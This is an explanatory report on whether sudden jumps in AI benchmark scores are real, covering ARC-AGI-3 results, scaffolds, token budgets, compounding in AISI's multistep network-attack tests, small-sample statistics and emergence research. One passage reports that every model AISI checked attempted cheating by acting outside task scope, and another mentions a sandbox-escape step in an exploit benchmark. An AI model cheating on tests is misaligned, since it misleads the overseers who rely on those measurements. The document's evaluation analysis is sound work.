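The score measures how efficiently a model plays as well as how far it gets. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Unfinished levels count as zero, and later levels carry more weight.

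Because of this rule, a score of 30% does not mean that a model solved 30% of the games. It is also a better result than it sounds, since OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones ARC Prize uses for official scores.

The table tracks how two developers' models performed on the private games with ARC Prize's standard test software. The November figures come from two posts by Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

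| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6: 0.50% | GPT-5.4: 0.20% |
| May | Opus 4.7: 0.18% | GPT-5.5: 0.43% |
| June | Opus 4.8: 1.5% | – |
| July | Opus 5: 30.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 7.8% |
| September | – | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% |
| November | Fable 5.2: 79% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% |

The rise from under 1% to more than 70% took several generations, but most of it came in a few large steps. The change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is a sharp jump. The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is borderline, because it qualifies as a sharp jump only if 7.8% counts as near zero.

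Looking only at Anthropic's Opus models again gives an incomplete picture. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize put the company's larger Fable models at around 20%. Fable 5 came out in June, six weeks before Opus 5, so Anthropic already had a model well above 1.5%.

Other developers' models improved at different times. In ARC Prize's *Results*, three versions of xAI's Grok scored 0.32% in July, 2.11% in August and 10.05% in September. The growth was steep, but there was no single dramatic jump. It also shows that a model's score can grow several-fold while staying too low for most people to notice.

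### What changed below 2%

The near-zero scores did not reflect some progress. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and found that both models often noticed what a single action did but failed to turn it into a rule for the whole game. They also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout and wasted actions testing the wrong rules.

ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 went further in some games. In one game built around mirror images, it found the rule almost at once and finished the first level in 24 actions. Opus 4.7 had needed 136 and never stated the rule. In another, Opus 4.8 completed three levels, then spent about 490 actions on the fourth, trying one wrong theory after another. It understood the early levels much better than Opus 4.7 had, but it scored only 1.5% overall.

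Staff at ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games the models solved. The finding means that a modest improvement in working out rules could raise a model's score on a game from almost nothing to nearly full marks.

Small differences near zero mean little, though. Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% and Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, a gap too small to show that Opus 4.7 was worse at the games. On the previous test in the series, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) generally treated any score below 5% as noise.

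### How much the test setup matters

ARC Prize's standard software gives every model the same minimal interface. The model sees the game and its own earlier notes, but the software discards the model's private reasoning after every action. When the record of play grows too long, the software deletes the oldest part.

OpenAI thought that this explained much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping the model's reasoning between actions and summarising old material instead of deleting it. With both settings on, the model scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI already used both settings in its products.

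The setup had a similar effect on GPT-6 Astra's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. With the adapted setup, Astra scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize turned its reasoning effort off. With the standard setup, it scored 17.5% at low effort and reached 62.7% only at maximum effort.

The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Many people instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those two figures come from different setups. TNW admits that its own earlier coverage made the same mistake.

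There is no published score for GPT-5.6 Sol on the private games with the adapted setup. The nearest figure is its 38.3% on the easier public games. Astra's 99.9% is still a very large improvement on that, but the increase no longer starts near zero. Whether OpenAI's step counts as a sharp jump therefore depends partly on the software around the model.

The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, but the adapted one is closer to what customers get, so it is the better guide for a developer deciding whether to release a model. A developer that relied only on the standard setup in July would have greatly underestimated how well GPT-5.6 Sol played these games in normal use.

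Even the standard setup changed during the year. The original instructions led OpenAI's and Google's models to reply with an action and no notes, which left almost no record for them to use in later turns. ARC Prize rewrote the instructions when it tested Opus 4.8 but did not retest the six earlier models because of the cost. GPT-5.5 therefore scored 0.43% under the old instructions, and some of the rise to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% may be due to the new ones. The change in instructions does not affect the later steps to Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

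Outside groups have reported larger effects. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, says that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands' tools, compared with an official score of 30.16%. That comparison probably overstates the effect, because outsiders can normally run only the public games.

Software written for particular games may also fail on others. In a test that ARC Prize commissioned at launch, specially built software raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

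### Did the models train for the test?

Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games. ARC Prize believes something similar happened with the two earlier tests in the series, either on purpose or by accident. During one check, Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour for each number in a puzzle although nobody had told it the colour code.

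Opus 5 gained much less on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games run by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder reports that it scored 43.4, about the same as Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. It did well on a game with common rules but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks training on similar games would produce this pattern.

Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated case, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later said that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

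The official ARC-AGI-3 games are private and deliberately unlike the public ones, so memorised answers cannot explain the rise in Opus 5's score. Practice on the general format could explain part of it. The ability seems real, but the rise probably overstates how much Opus 5 improved at unfamiliar problems in general.

GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on a broad index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced, TNW reports. It did better on some tests in the index and worse on others, including scientific programming. A developer tracking only the average would have seen no change, even though this generation made the biggest gain on ARC-AGI-3.

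### Scores with no room to jump

Scores on some tests rose little because they were already close to the maximum. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Opus 4.6 answered 91.3% correctly and Mythos Preview 94.6%. A perfect model could have gained only 8.7 points over Opus 4.6, or fewer if some of the official answers are wrong.

The share of wrong answers, which is more informative here, fell by more than a third, from 8.7% to 5.4%. That is a worthwhile improvement, although Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already scored 94.3%. The small rise in the headline score is therefore no evidence that Mythos Preview was only slightly better at science. Harder questions might or might not have shown a much larger gap.

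The same thing happened on ARC-AGI-2, where OpenAI's o3 had scored 3% in May 2025. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5%, and GPT-6 Astra raised the score only to 95.0%. Between the same two models, the standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

A mathematics contest is harder to classify. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the proof problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after the model's training data ended. Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%, so the gain is one of the largest in a single generation in Anthropic's results, but it did not start from near zero. GPT-5.4 had also scored 95.2%, so Anthropic was mostly catching up with a rival.

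The table below sorts the main cases. "Ordinary" gains are those where the older model already succeeded fairly often, and some of them are large.

| Type of change | Test | Earlier score | Later score | Same setup? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-generation jump | ARC-AGI-3 | Opus 4.8: 1.5% (June 2026) | Opus 5: 30.2% (July 2026) | Yes, standard software |
| One-generation jump (borderline) | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 7.8% (July 2026) | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% (September 2026) | Yes, standard software |
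| Fast climb | Remote Labor Index | Best agent: 2.5% (October 2025) | Fable 5.2: 41.3% (November 2026) | Same index, different agents and effort settings |
| Fast climb | ARC-AGI-2 | o3: 3% (May 2025) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 95.8% (November 2026) | Same benchmark, different effort settings |
| Ordinary gain | SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.6: 53.4% (February 2026) | Mythos Preview: 77.8% (April 2026) | Broadly similar |
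| Ordinary gain | USA Mathematical Olympiad | Opus 4.6: 42.3% (February 2026) | Mythos Preview: 97.6% (April 2026) | Same problems |
| Ordinary gain | AutomationBench | Fable 5.1: 31.4% (September 2026) | Fable 5.2: 51.4% (November 2026) | Yes |
| Ordinary gain | OSWorld 2.1 | Fable 5.1: 83.5% (September 2026) | Fable 5.2: 89.3% (November 2026) | Yes |
| Ordinary gain, near the ceiling | GPQA Diamond | Opus 4.6: 91.3% (February 2026) | Mythos Preview: 94.6% (April 2026) | Same questions |
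| Too uncertain to classify | METR 50% time horizon | Opus 4.6: about 12 hours (February 2026) | Early Mythos Preview: at least 16 hours (published May 2026) | Same method, too few long tasks |

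## How much of a jump can the measurement produce?

A model that improves steadily can seem to leap forward if testers give credit only for finished tasks. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) made the first full case for this explanation. It was a response to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not.

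### Scoring the same answers in a different way

Arithmetic was one of the best-known examples. When testers counted only exactly correct answers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models suddenly seemed able to add four-digit numbers once they reached a certain size.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. If each token has the same chance p of being right, and errors are independent, the chance of getting all L tokens right is

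accuracy = p^L

Suppose p, the probability that a model gets each token right, rises from 60% to 90%. Accuracy on one-token answers rises by the same amount, but accuracy on five-token answers rises from 8% to 59%. The second rise looks like a jump, although both come from the same improvement.

Schaeffer and colleagues had four sizes of GPT-3 add four-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. They then scored each answer by how many tokens would have to change to make it correct. With this scoring, the same answers now showed smooth improvement from small to large models.

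They also gave the models more questions, because a test with 100 questions cannot detect a success rate well below 1%. With enough questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on exact answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which researchers had reported many emergent abilities. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives a point only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rates the correct option as the most likely. When the team took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had seemed to jump and re-scored them using the probability the models gave to each option, the jumps disappeared.

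Finally, the researchers deliberately created jumps. As some small image-processing networks grew, their errors fell smoothly, but a score that counted only images with errors below a chosen level rose sharply.

These results show that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not that scoring rules produce every jump. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues are more cautious, writing that language models may still have emergent abilities and that some may appear abruptly. They could not test several model families with reported jumps because those models were private. They also compared different sizes within a model family, whereas a new generation may differ from the last in its training data and methods as well.

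The all-or-nothing score may also be the one that matters. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and an exploit that fails at the last step does not give the attacker control. Smooth progress in a model's underlying ability can therefore lead to a sudden change in what people can do with it.

### An attack with 32 steps

A test by AISI shows the same effect in hacking. The test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The model starts with no passwords and must work its way through about 20 machines, according to The Decoder. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

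AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports ten attempts each by Opus 4.6 and an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished three times, which no model had done before.

Suppose that every step has the same chance p of success and that an attempt ends at the first failure. The average number of completed steps is then

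p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p)

and the chance of finishing is p³². We can use the observed averages to work out p for each model:

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview (early checkpoint) |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed | 16 | 22 |
| Implied success rate per step | 95.3% | 97.6% |
| Implied chance of finishing | 21% | 46% |
| Actual finishes | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

In this simple model, halving the failure rate per step, from 4.7% to 2.4%, more than doubles the chance of finishing.

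Both models finished less often than the calculation predicts. Bad luck could explain either result alone. A model with a 21% chance of finishing would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time, and one with a 46% chance would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about 25% of the time. The chance of both happening is about 2%.

A better explanation is that some steps are much harder than others. A model that always completed the first 16 steps and always failed the 17th would average 16 steps and never finish.

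The averages suggest something like this happened. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps over its ten attempts. Its three full runs account for 96 of them, so the other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, barely more than Opus 4.6's average. If all steps were equally hard, the failed attempts would have averaged only 13 or 14. Both models seem to have often got stuck somewhere in the middle, and Mythos Preview sometimes got through and finished.

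A hard step can also hide what a model could do later in a task. The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview never completed AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the result does not necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial systems, as AISI notes.

The calculation also simplifies the attempts. A model can retry a failed step until it runs out of tokens, so p is the chance that it eventually gets past a step.

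### How much of a jump can compounding explain?

Compounding can only magnify an existing improvement, so even a jump that comes purely from compounding can require a lot of progress. To go from a 1% to a 50% chance of finishing 32 equal steps, a model must cut its failure rate per step from about 13% to 2%, a sixfold improvement.

The jump in the Firefox test, where full exploits rose from 0.8% to 72%, would require a larger improvement per step. If writing an exploit took ten equally hard steps, the failure rate per step would have had to fall from about 38% to 3%. With more steps, both failure rates would be lower, but the proportional drop would be even larger.

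If the steps differ in difficulty, Mythos Preview might have improved greatly at just one or two of them. Either way, all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the Firefox result without a large real gain on at least one step.

### What ten attempts can show

A model that fails all ten attempts at a task may still be able to do it. With a true success rate of 26%, it would fail all ten about 5% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, Opus 4.6's zero successes in ten attempts at The Last Ones are therefore compatible with any true success rate up to 26%.

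If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the most common formula for a margin of error gives 0% plus or minus zero, which wrongly implies that success is impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this kind of formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

The early checkpoint's 3 out of 10 is just as imprecise. An exact 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

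Fisher's exact test is a way to compare two small sets of results. It starts by assuming that the two models are equally good, so that the three successes could have fallen anywhere among the 20 attempts. The chance that all three would fall among Mythos Preview's ten is

(10 × 9 × 8) / (20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 0.11

Researchers usually treat a difference as real only if this figure is below 0.05, so the finishes alone are weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better. With 20 attempts each and the same success rates, the figure would be about 0.01.

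The average number of steps completed is useful because it includes the progress made in failed attempts. It may reveal a difference when too few attempts finish to show one.

Some older models had even fewer attempts. AISI gave Opus 4.5, for example, only five at the full token budget. Zero successes in five attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%, so a jump from "zero" may look sharper than it is because the older model had too few attempts.

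Running more attempts on a single task is affordable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a run at about $10 on its shorter hacking tasks, even with a budget of 50 million tokens. But the cost adds up when testers need many runs of many tasks for every model. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

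People also tend to notice the largest jump among many results. If a developer ran 50 independent tests on two equally good models, there would be a 92% chance that at least one test showed a difference significant at the 0.05 level by luck. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar point about BIG-Bench, which has at least 220 tasks. With about 40 scoring rules per task and about ten model families, there are tens of thousands of combinations in which a jump could appear.

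### Many attempts at the same few problems

A large number of attempts can also mislead if they all involve the same few problems. Suppose a model can always exploit 10% of software flaws and can never exploit the rest. A tester picks ten flaws at random and gives the model 25 attempts at each. There is a 35% chance that the model can exploit none of the ten, in which case it fails all 250 attempts.

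If those 250 attempts were independent, the tester could conclude that the true success rate was probably below about 1.2%. The true rate is 10%. The extra attempts make it more certain that the model cannot exploit these ten flaws, but they don't show whether it can exploit others.

Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes in the Firefox test relied on the same two bugs. It succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, or 72%, with a margin of about 5.5 percentage points either way by a simple calculation. That margin applies only to a repeat of the test with the same crashes, not to other bugs.

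Statisticians deal with this by treating attempts at the same problem as a cluster. Miller worked out how to do this for AI tests in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, reports that the resulting standard errors can be more than three times as large as the simple ones. If the error is three times as large, 250 attempts give only as much precision as about 28 independent ones.

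When AISI estimates time horizons, it repeatedly resamples both the tasks and the runs to see how much the estimate depends on which ones it used. It can't do the same with company networks in The Last Ones, because that test has only one. Even a hundred attempts would show only how well a model attacks that network.

### Token budgets

A token budget that is too small can hide a jump completely. AISI found that no model it tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. If the limit had been 10 million, neither Opus 4.6 nor Mythos Preview would have finished even once.

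Changing the token budget between tests can create a jump in scores. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million.

The size of the effect varies a lot between tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with much larger budgets than usual. The models had five attempts at each task in each version of the test and could submit more than one answer per attempt.

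| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
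| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are small partly because testers already use large token budgets for them. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but extra tokens still made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. If so, hacking tests are especially sensitive to the budget.

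Testing both models with the same token budget prevents a false jump, but it can still hide a real one, because newer models tend to make better use of extra tokens. For models from the past year, AISI's trend in hacking ability is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder reports a doubling time of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

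McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at the same budgets over a wide range. If the newer model's score is still rising at the largest budget, the test has not reached that model's limit.

### Retries and scaffolds

The number of answers a model may submit also affects its score. In the same experiments, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. Compared with counting only the first answer, this raised average scores by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam.

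The gain from extra submissions also depends on whether the model learns that an answer was wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it did not. Such feedback is realistic for an attacker, who can see whether an exploit works, but less so for someone who needs an expert opinion and can't check it.

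Even a sensible rule for summarising results can make progress look sharper by hiding much of the early improvement. To rule out lucky successes, McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two attempts. With five attempts, a model that solves a task 10% of the time would pass this rule 8% of the time. At a 30% success rate it would pass 47% of the time, and at 50%, 81% of the time.

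Scaffolds can affect scores as much as budgets do, as the two setups for ARC-AGI-3 showed. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold for all six models, which makes the comparison fair. But a scaffold can suit one model better than another, and a custom one might raise all the scores, so even a fair comparison may underestimate what a skilled user could do with the newer model.

### Saturation, contamination and cheating

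Saturation can hide a jump on AISI's shorter hacking tasks. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a low limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps that limit partly because time horizons become impossible to calculate without it.

Perfect results on six tasks are also weaker evidence than they seem. If the six are a random sample of similar tasks, the result is compatible with the model failing up to 39% of all such tasks.

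Contamination usually creates false jumps. A newer model's training data often runs to a later date, so it may include answers that appeared online after the older model was trained. This gives the newer model an advantage unrelated to ability. McFadyen and colleagues warn that this may have helped newer models on FrontierMath, some of whose problems are public. The best check is to use problems newer than both models' training data, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra on recent browser flaws.

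Models can also pass a test by cheating, which AISI defines as acting outside the scope of the task. Every model AISI checked for cheating attempted it. The Decoder reports rates of 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheats. Cheating could therefore inflate any model's score, but these figures give no reason to think it explains Mythos Preview's lead.

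### Two checkpoints under one name

The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

The strength of the evidence for a jump from Opus 4.6 depends on the checkpoint. With the early checkpoint, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.11, so the difference could easily be luck. With the newer one, the p-value is about 0.005, and the difference is hard to attribute to chance.

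The evidence that the newer checkpoint was better than the early one is less clear. The same test gives a p-value of 0.18 for 6 finishes against 3 on The Last Ones, so that difference alone could be luck. The three finishes on Cooling Tower also suggest that the newer checkpoint was better.

Epoch AI identifies the newer checkpoint as the version Anthropic gave its Project Glasswing partners in April. AISI's first published results therefore came from an earlier and probably weaker model than the one those partners were using. For a release decision, tests of an early checkpoint are useful as a warning, but the developer needs to repeat the important ones on the version it plans to release.

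### Checking a claimed jump

- Make sure that the comparison is with the model's direct predecessor, and find out which checkpoint of each model the testers used.
- Look for the number of attempts and the number of different problems. If the older model scored zero, work out the highest success rate that would fit that result.
- See whether there is a score for partial progress. If it rose only a little while full successes shot up, compounding or one hard step may explain the jump.
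- Compare the token budgets, scaffolds and rules on retries. Check whether scores were still rising when the tokens ran out.
- Ask whether either model was too close to 0% or 100% for the test to measure it properly.
- Check whether the problems or their answers were public before the newer model's training ended, and whether anyone looked for cheating.
- Find out how many other tests the developer ran and whether they show a similar improvement.

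## Do models really gain abilities suddenly?

Scoring rules can exaggerate a jump, but a model's internal workings may also change abruptly. Researchers have argued about this since 2022, when Wei and colleagues collected examples of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. They called these abilities emergent, meaning that smaller models lacked them and could not be used to predict them. Performance stays close to random guessing over a wide range of model sizes, then rises well above it.

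One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), where scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models showed the same jump, but only at 68 billion parameters. The table gives some of the other thresholds.

| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
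|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering truthfully where many people hold false beliefs | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The ability in the second row could have grown gradually, because GPT-3 had no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold gap. Comparing two commercial generations leaves the same uncertainty, because it gives only two data points.

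The last row shows the risk of concluding too much from a chance-level score. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the word-meaning test when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be the cause. PaLM later succeeded without the changes they had proposed, mainly because it was much bigger.

### More than size changes between generations

Wei et al. and Schaeffer et al. both mostly compared models of different sizes within a family. Commercial generations may also differ in data, tools and reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and successful behaviour becomes more likely.

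These differences can move a threshold a long way. When researchers trained models to write out the intermediate steps of a sum, the technique began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters. Without it, GPT-3 began to add much shorter numbers only at 175 billion parameters. The two results don't measure quite the same thing, but they show that a threshold depends on the training method as well as the ability.

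Anthropic says the faster progress in general ability at Mythos Preview came from specific advances by its human researchers. A curve based only on model size would not have accounted for them.

The definition also combines newness with surprise. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025) reviews the idea across physics, biology and the social sciences and defines an emergent property by novelty alone, meaning that the whole system has it and the parts do not. McKenzie argues that nobody has established whether emergence must also be abrupt or unpredictable. A new ability in a language model could likewise appear slowly, or quickly but predictably.

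### Thresholds in training loss

The main measure of progress in a language model's first stage of training is its loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the text that actually comes next. For N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. Wei and colleagues examined six tasks with sharp jumps and found that loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores stayed near zero or chance. Something was getting better before the scores showed it.

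Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested them at many points during training. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On several benchmarks, including exam questions and school mathematics problems, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to a threshold of about 2.2, then improved.

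The threshold remained on multiple-choice questions when the team gave credit for the probability each model assigned to the right answer. This is evidence that all-or-nothing scoring does not explain every jump, although it does explain many of those that Schaeffer and colleagues studied.

A loss of 2.2 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 11% on average (geometric mean). That figure has no special significance outside this experiment, because loss depends on the text and on how the software divides it into tokens. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) note that the link between loss and ability can disappear completely when the test material differs from the training data. This kind of loss also covers only the first stage of training, and much of the difference between recent models may come from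 later stages.

### The same training run, repeated

Some jumps may depend on luck. A training run starts from random numbers, and changing the "seed" that generates them changes the finished model, sometimes a lot.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained many small models that differed only in their random seed. On tasks with longer sequences than those seen in training, the models fell into two distinct groups, those that learned the general rule and those that failed. Larger models were more likely to learn it, and this likelihood could rise gradually even though each model either had the ability or didn't.

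Suppose 20% of training runs succeed at one model size and 80% at the next. A developer that trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success. That result would look like a sudden jump, although the odds had shifted steadily.

The experiment used small models and artificial tasks, and a leading model costs far too much to train dozens of times for comparison. So nobody knows how much of the difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came from their random seeds. Luck is unlikely to explain most of it, because Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 did even better on the Firefox test, but it could still affect when a developer first sees an ability.

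### Changes inside the model

Researchers can sometimes watch an ability form inside a small model. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a mechanism that helps a model continue a pattern. When a word appears a second time, the mechanism finds what followed it the first time and predicts the same thing again. The mechanism formed during a short period early in training, and the models' ability to use earlier text improved sharply at the same time.

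In another case, a model's internal workings changed gradually while its behaviour changed suddenly. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small model on a form of addition in which numbers wrap around after 112, like hours on a clock. The model first memorised its training examples. Much later, it abruptly began to solve sums it had never seen. The team worked out the model's method and found that it had been developing well before the scores rose. The sudden improvement came when training removed the memorised answers.

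The two studies support different conclusions, so a sudden change in behaviour does not reveal what kind of change happened inside the model. Berti and colleagues favour a stricter test of emergence, based on work by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell. The test is whether researchers can identify a simple internal mechanism that explains the ability, and whether altering it changes what the model does. By Berti and colleagues' count, Wei and colleagues listed 137 emergent abilities, and most have never been tested this way. As far as the public evidence shows, neither has exploit development in Mythos Preview.

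### Many small skills

A different view is that models constantly acquire small skills, and that a jump appears when a test depends on only one or a few of them. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) set this out in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that each skill is all or nothing, that some skills are useful far more often than others, and that a model learns the most useful first. If the k-th skill is useful with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), a model that has learned the first n skills has a remaining loss proportional to

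n^−α

The loss falls smoothly as n grows, because each new skill reduces it only slightly. In the team's experiments with small networks on artificial tasks, individual skills appeared abruptly while the average loss fell smoothly.

Under this theory, sudden changes still happen, but on a smaller scale, where most benchmarks average them away. Scores on a broad coding test would rise steadily, while scores on a task that depended on one rare skill could go from zero to near-perfect. ExploitBench looks somewhat like the second case, because many models got stuck at the same step, escaping the sandbox.

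*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) considers tasks that need several skills at once. Under its assumptions, making a model about ten times larger doubles the number of skills it can combine with the same competence. If a model can combine two skills, for example, one about ten times larger could combine four equally well.

If there are 1,000 basic skills, there are about 500,000 possible pairs and 41 billion possible groups of four. No training data could include good examples of them all, so a model that can combine the skills in most groups of four must be able to do things it was never shown. That makes untrained abilities plausible in principle. But the theory covers the first stage of training and treats skills as interchangeable, and skills as different as exploiting a browser and writing a sonnet presumably aren't interchangeable.

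### Reinforcement learning and agents

Reinforcement learning can also make an ability rise quickly, because a model needs some successes to learn from, and each one makes the next more likely. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a task during training. With a 0.1% success rate, it has a 6% chance of succeeding at least once. At 1% the chance is 47%, and at 5% it is 96%. A modest improvement in the starting model can therefore determine whether reinforcement learning has any successes to reinforce.

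It is less clear whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes existing ones reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models with this training did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more problems when given many attempts. The training had mostly made the models produce good answers more often.

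Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) continued the training for much longer in *ProRL* and reached a different conclusion. Their model solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt. The difference in training length may partly explain the disagreement. Both studies used models far smaller than today's leading ones.

A jump in pass@1 can mean that a model gained a new ability or that it became more reliable at something it could already do. If the older model could succeed once in a few hundred attempts, a patient attacker had the ability before the jump. The Firefox results seem to include both changes. Mythos Preview was far more reliable than Opus 4.6, and it also exploited four bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one.

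Berti and colleagues describe work in which reinforcement learning moves models from getting individual steps right towards planning. They also discuss groups of AI agents that settle on shared conventions without instruction. A developer that tests one agent at a time would not see this group behaviour before release.

### Was hacking a by-product of better coding?

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, and that the ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* makes a milder claim, that the model's strength in security results directly from its broader ability to understand and modify complex software.

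The claim has a practical consequence, which Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* drew out in April. Every leading developer is pursuing the same general improvements, so others should soon have models like this whether or not they want them. (Platformer's columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

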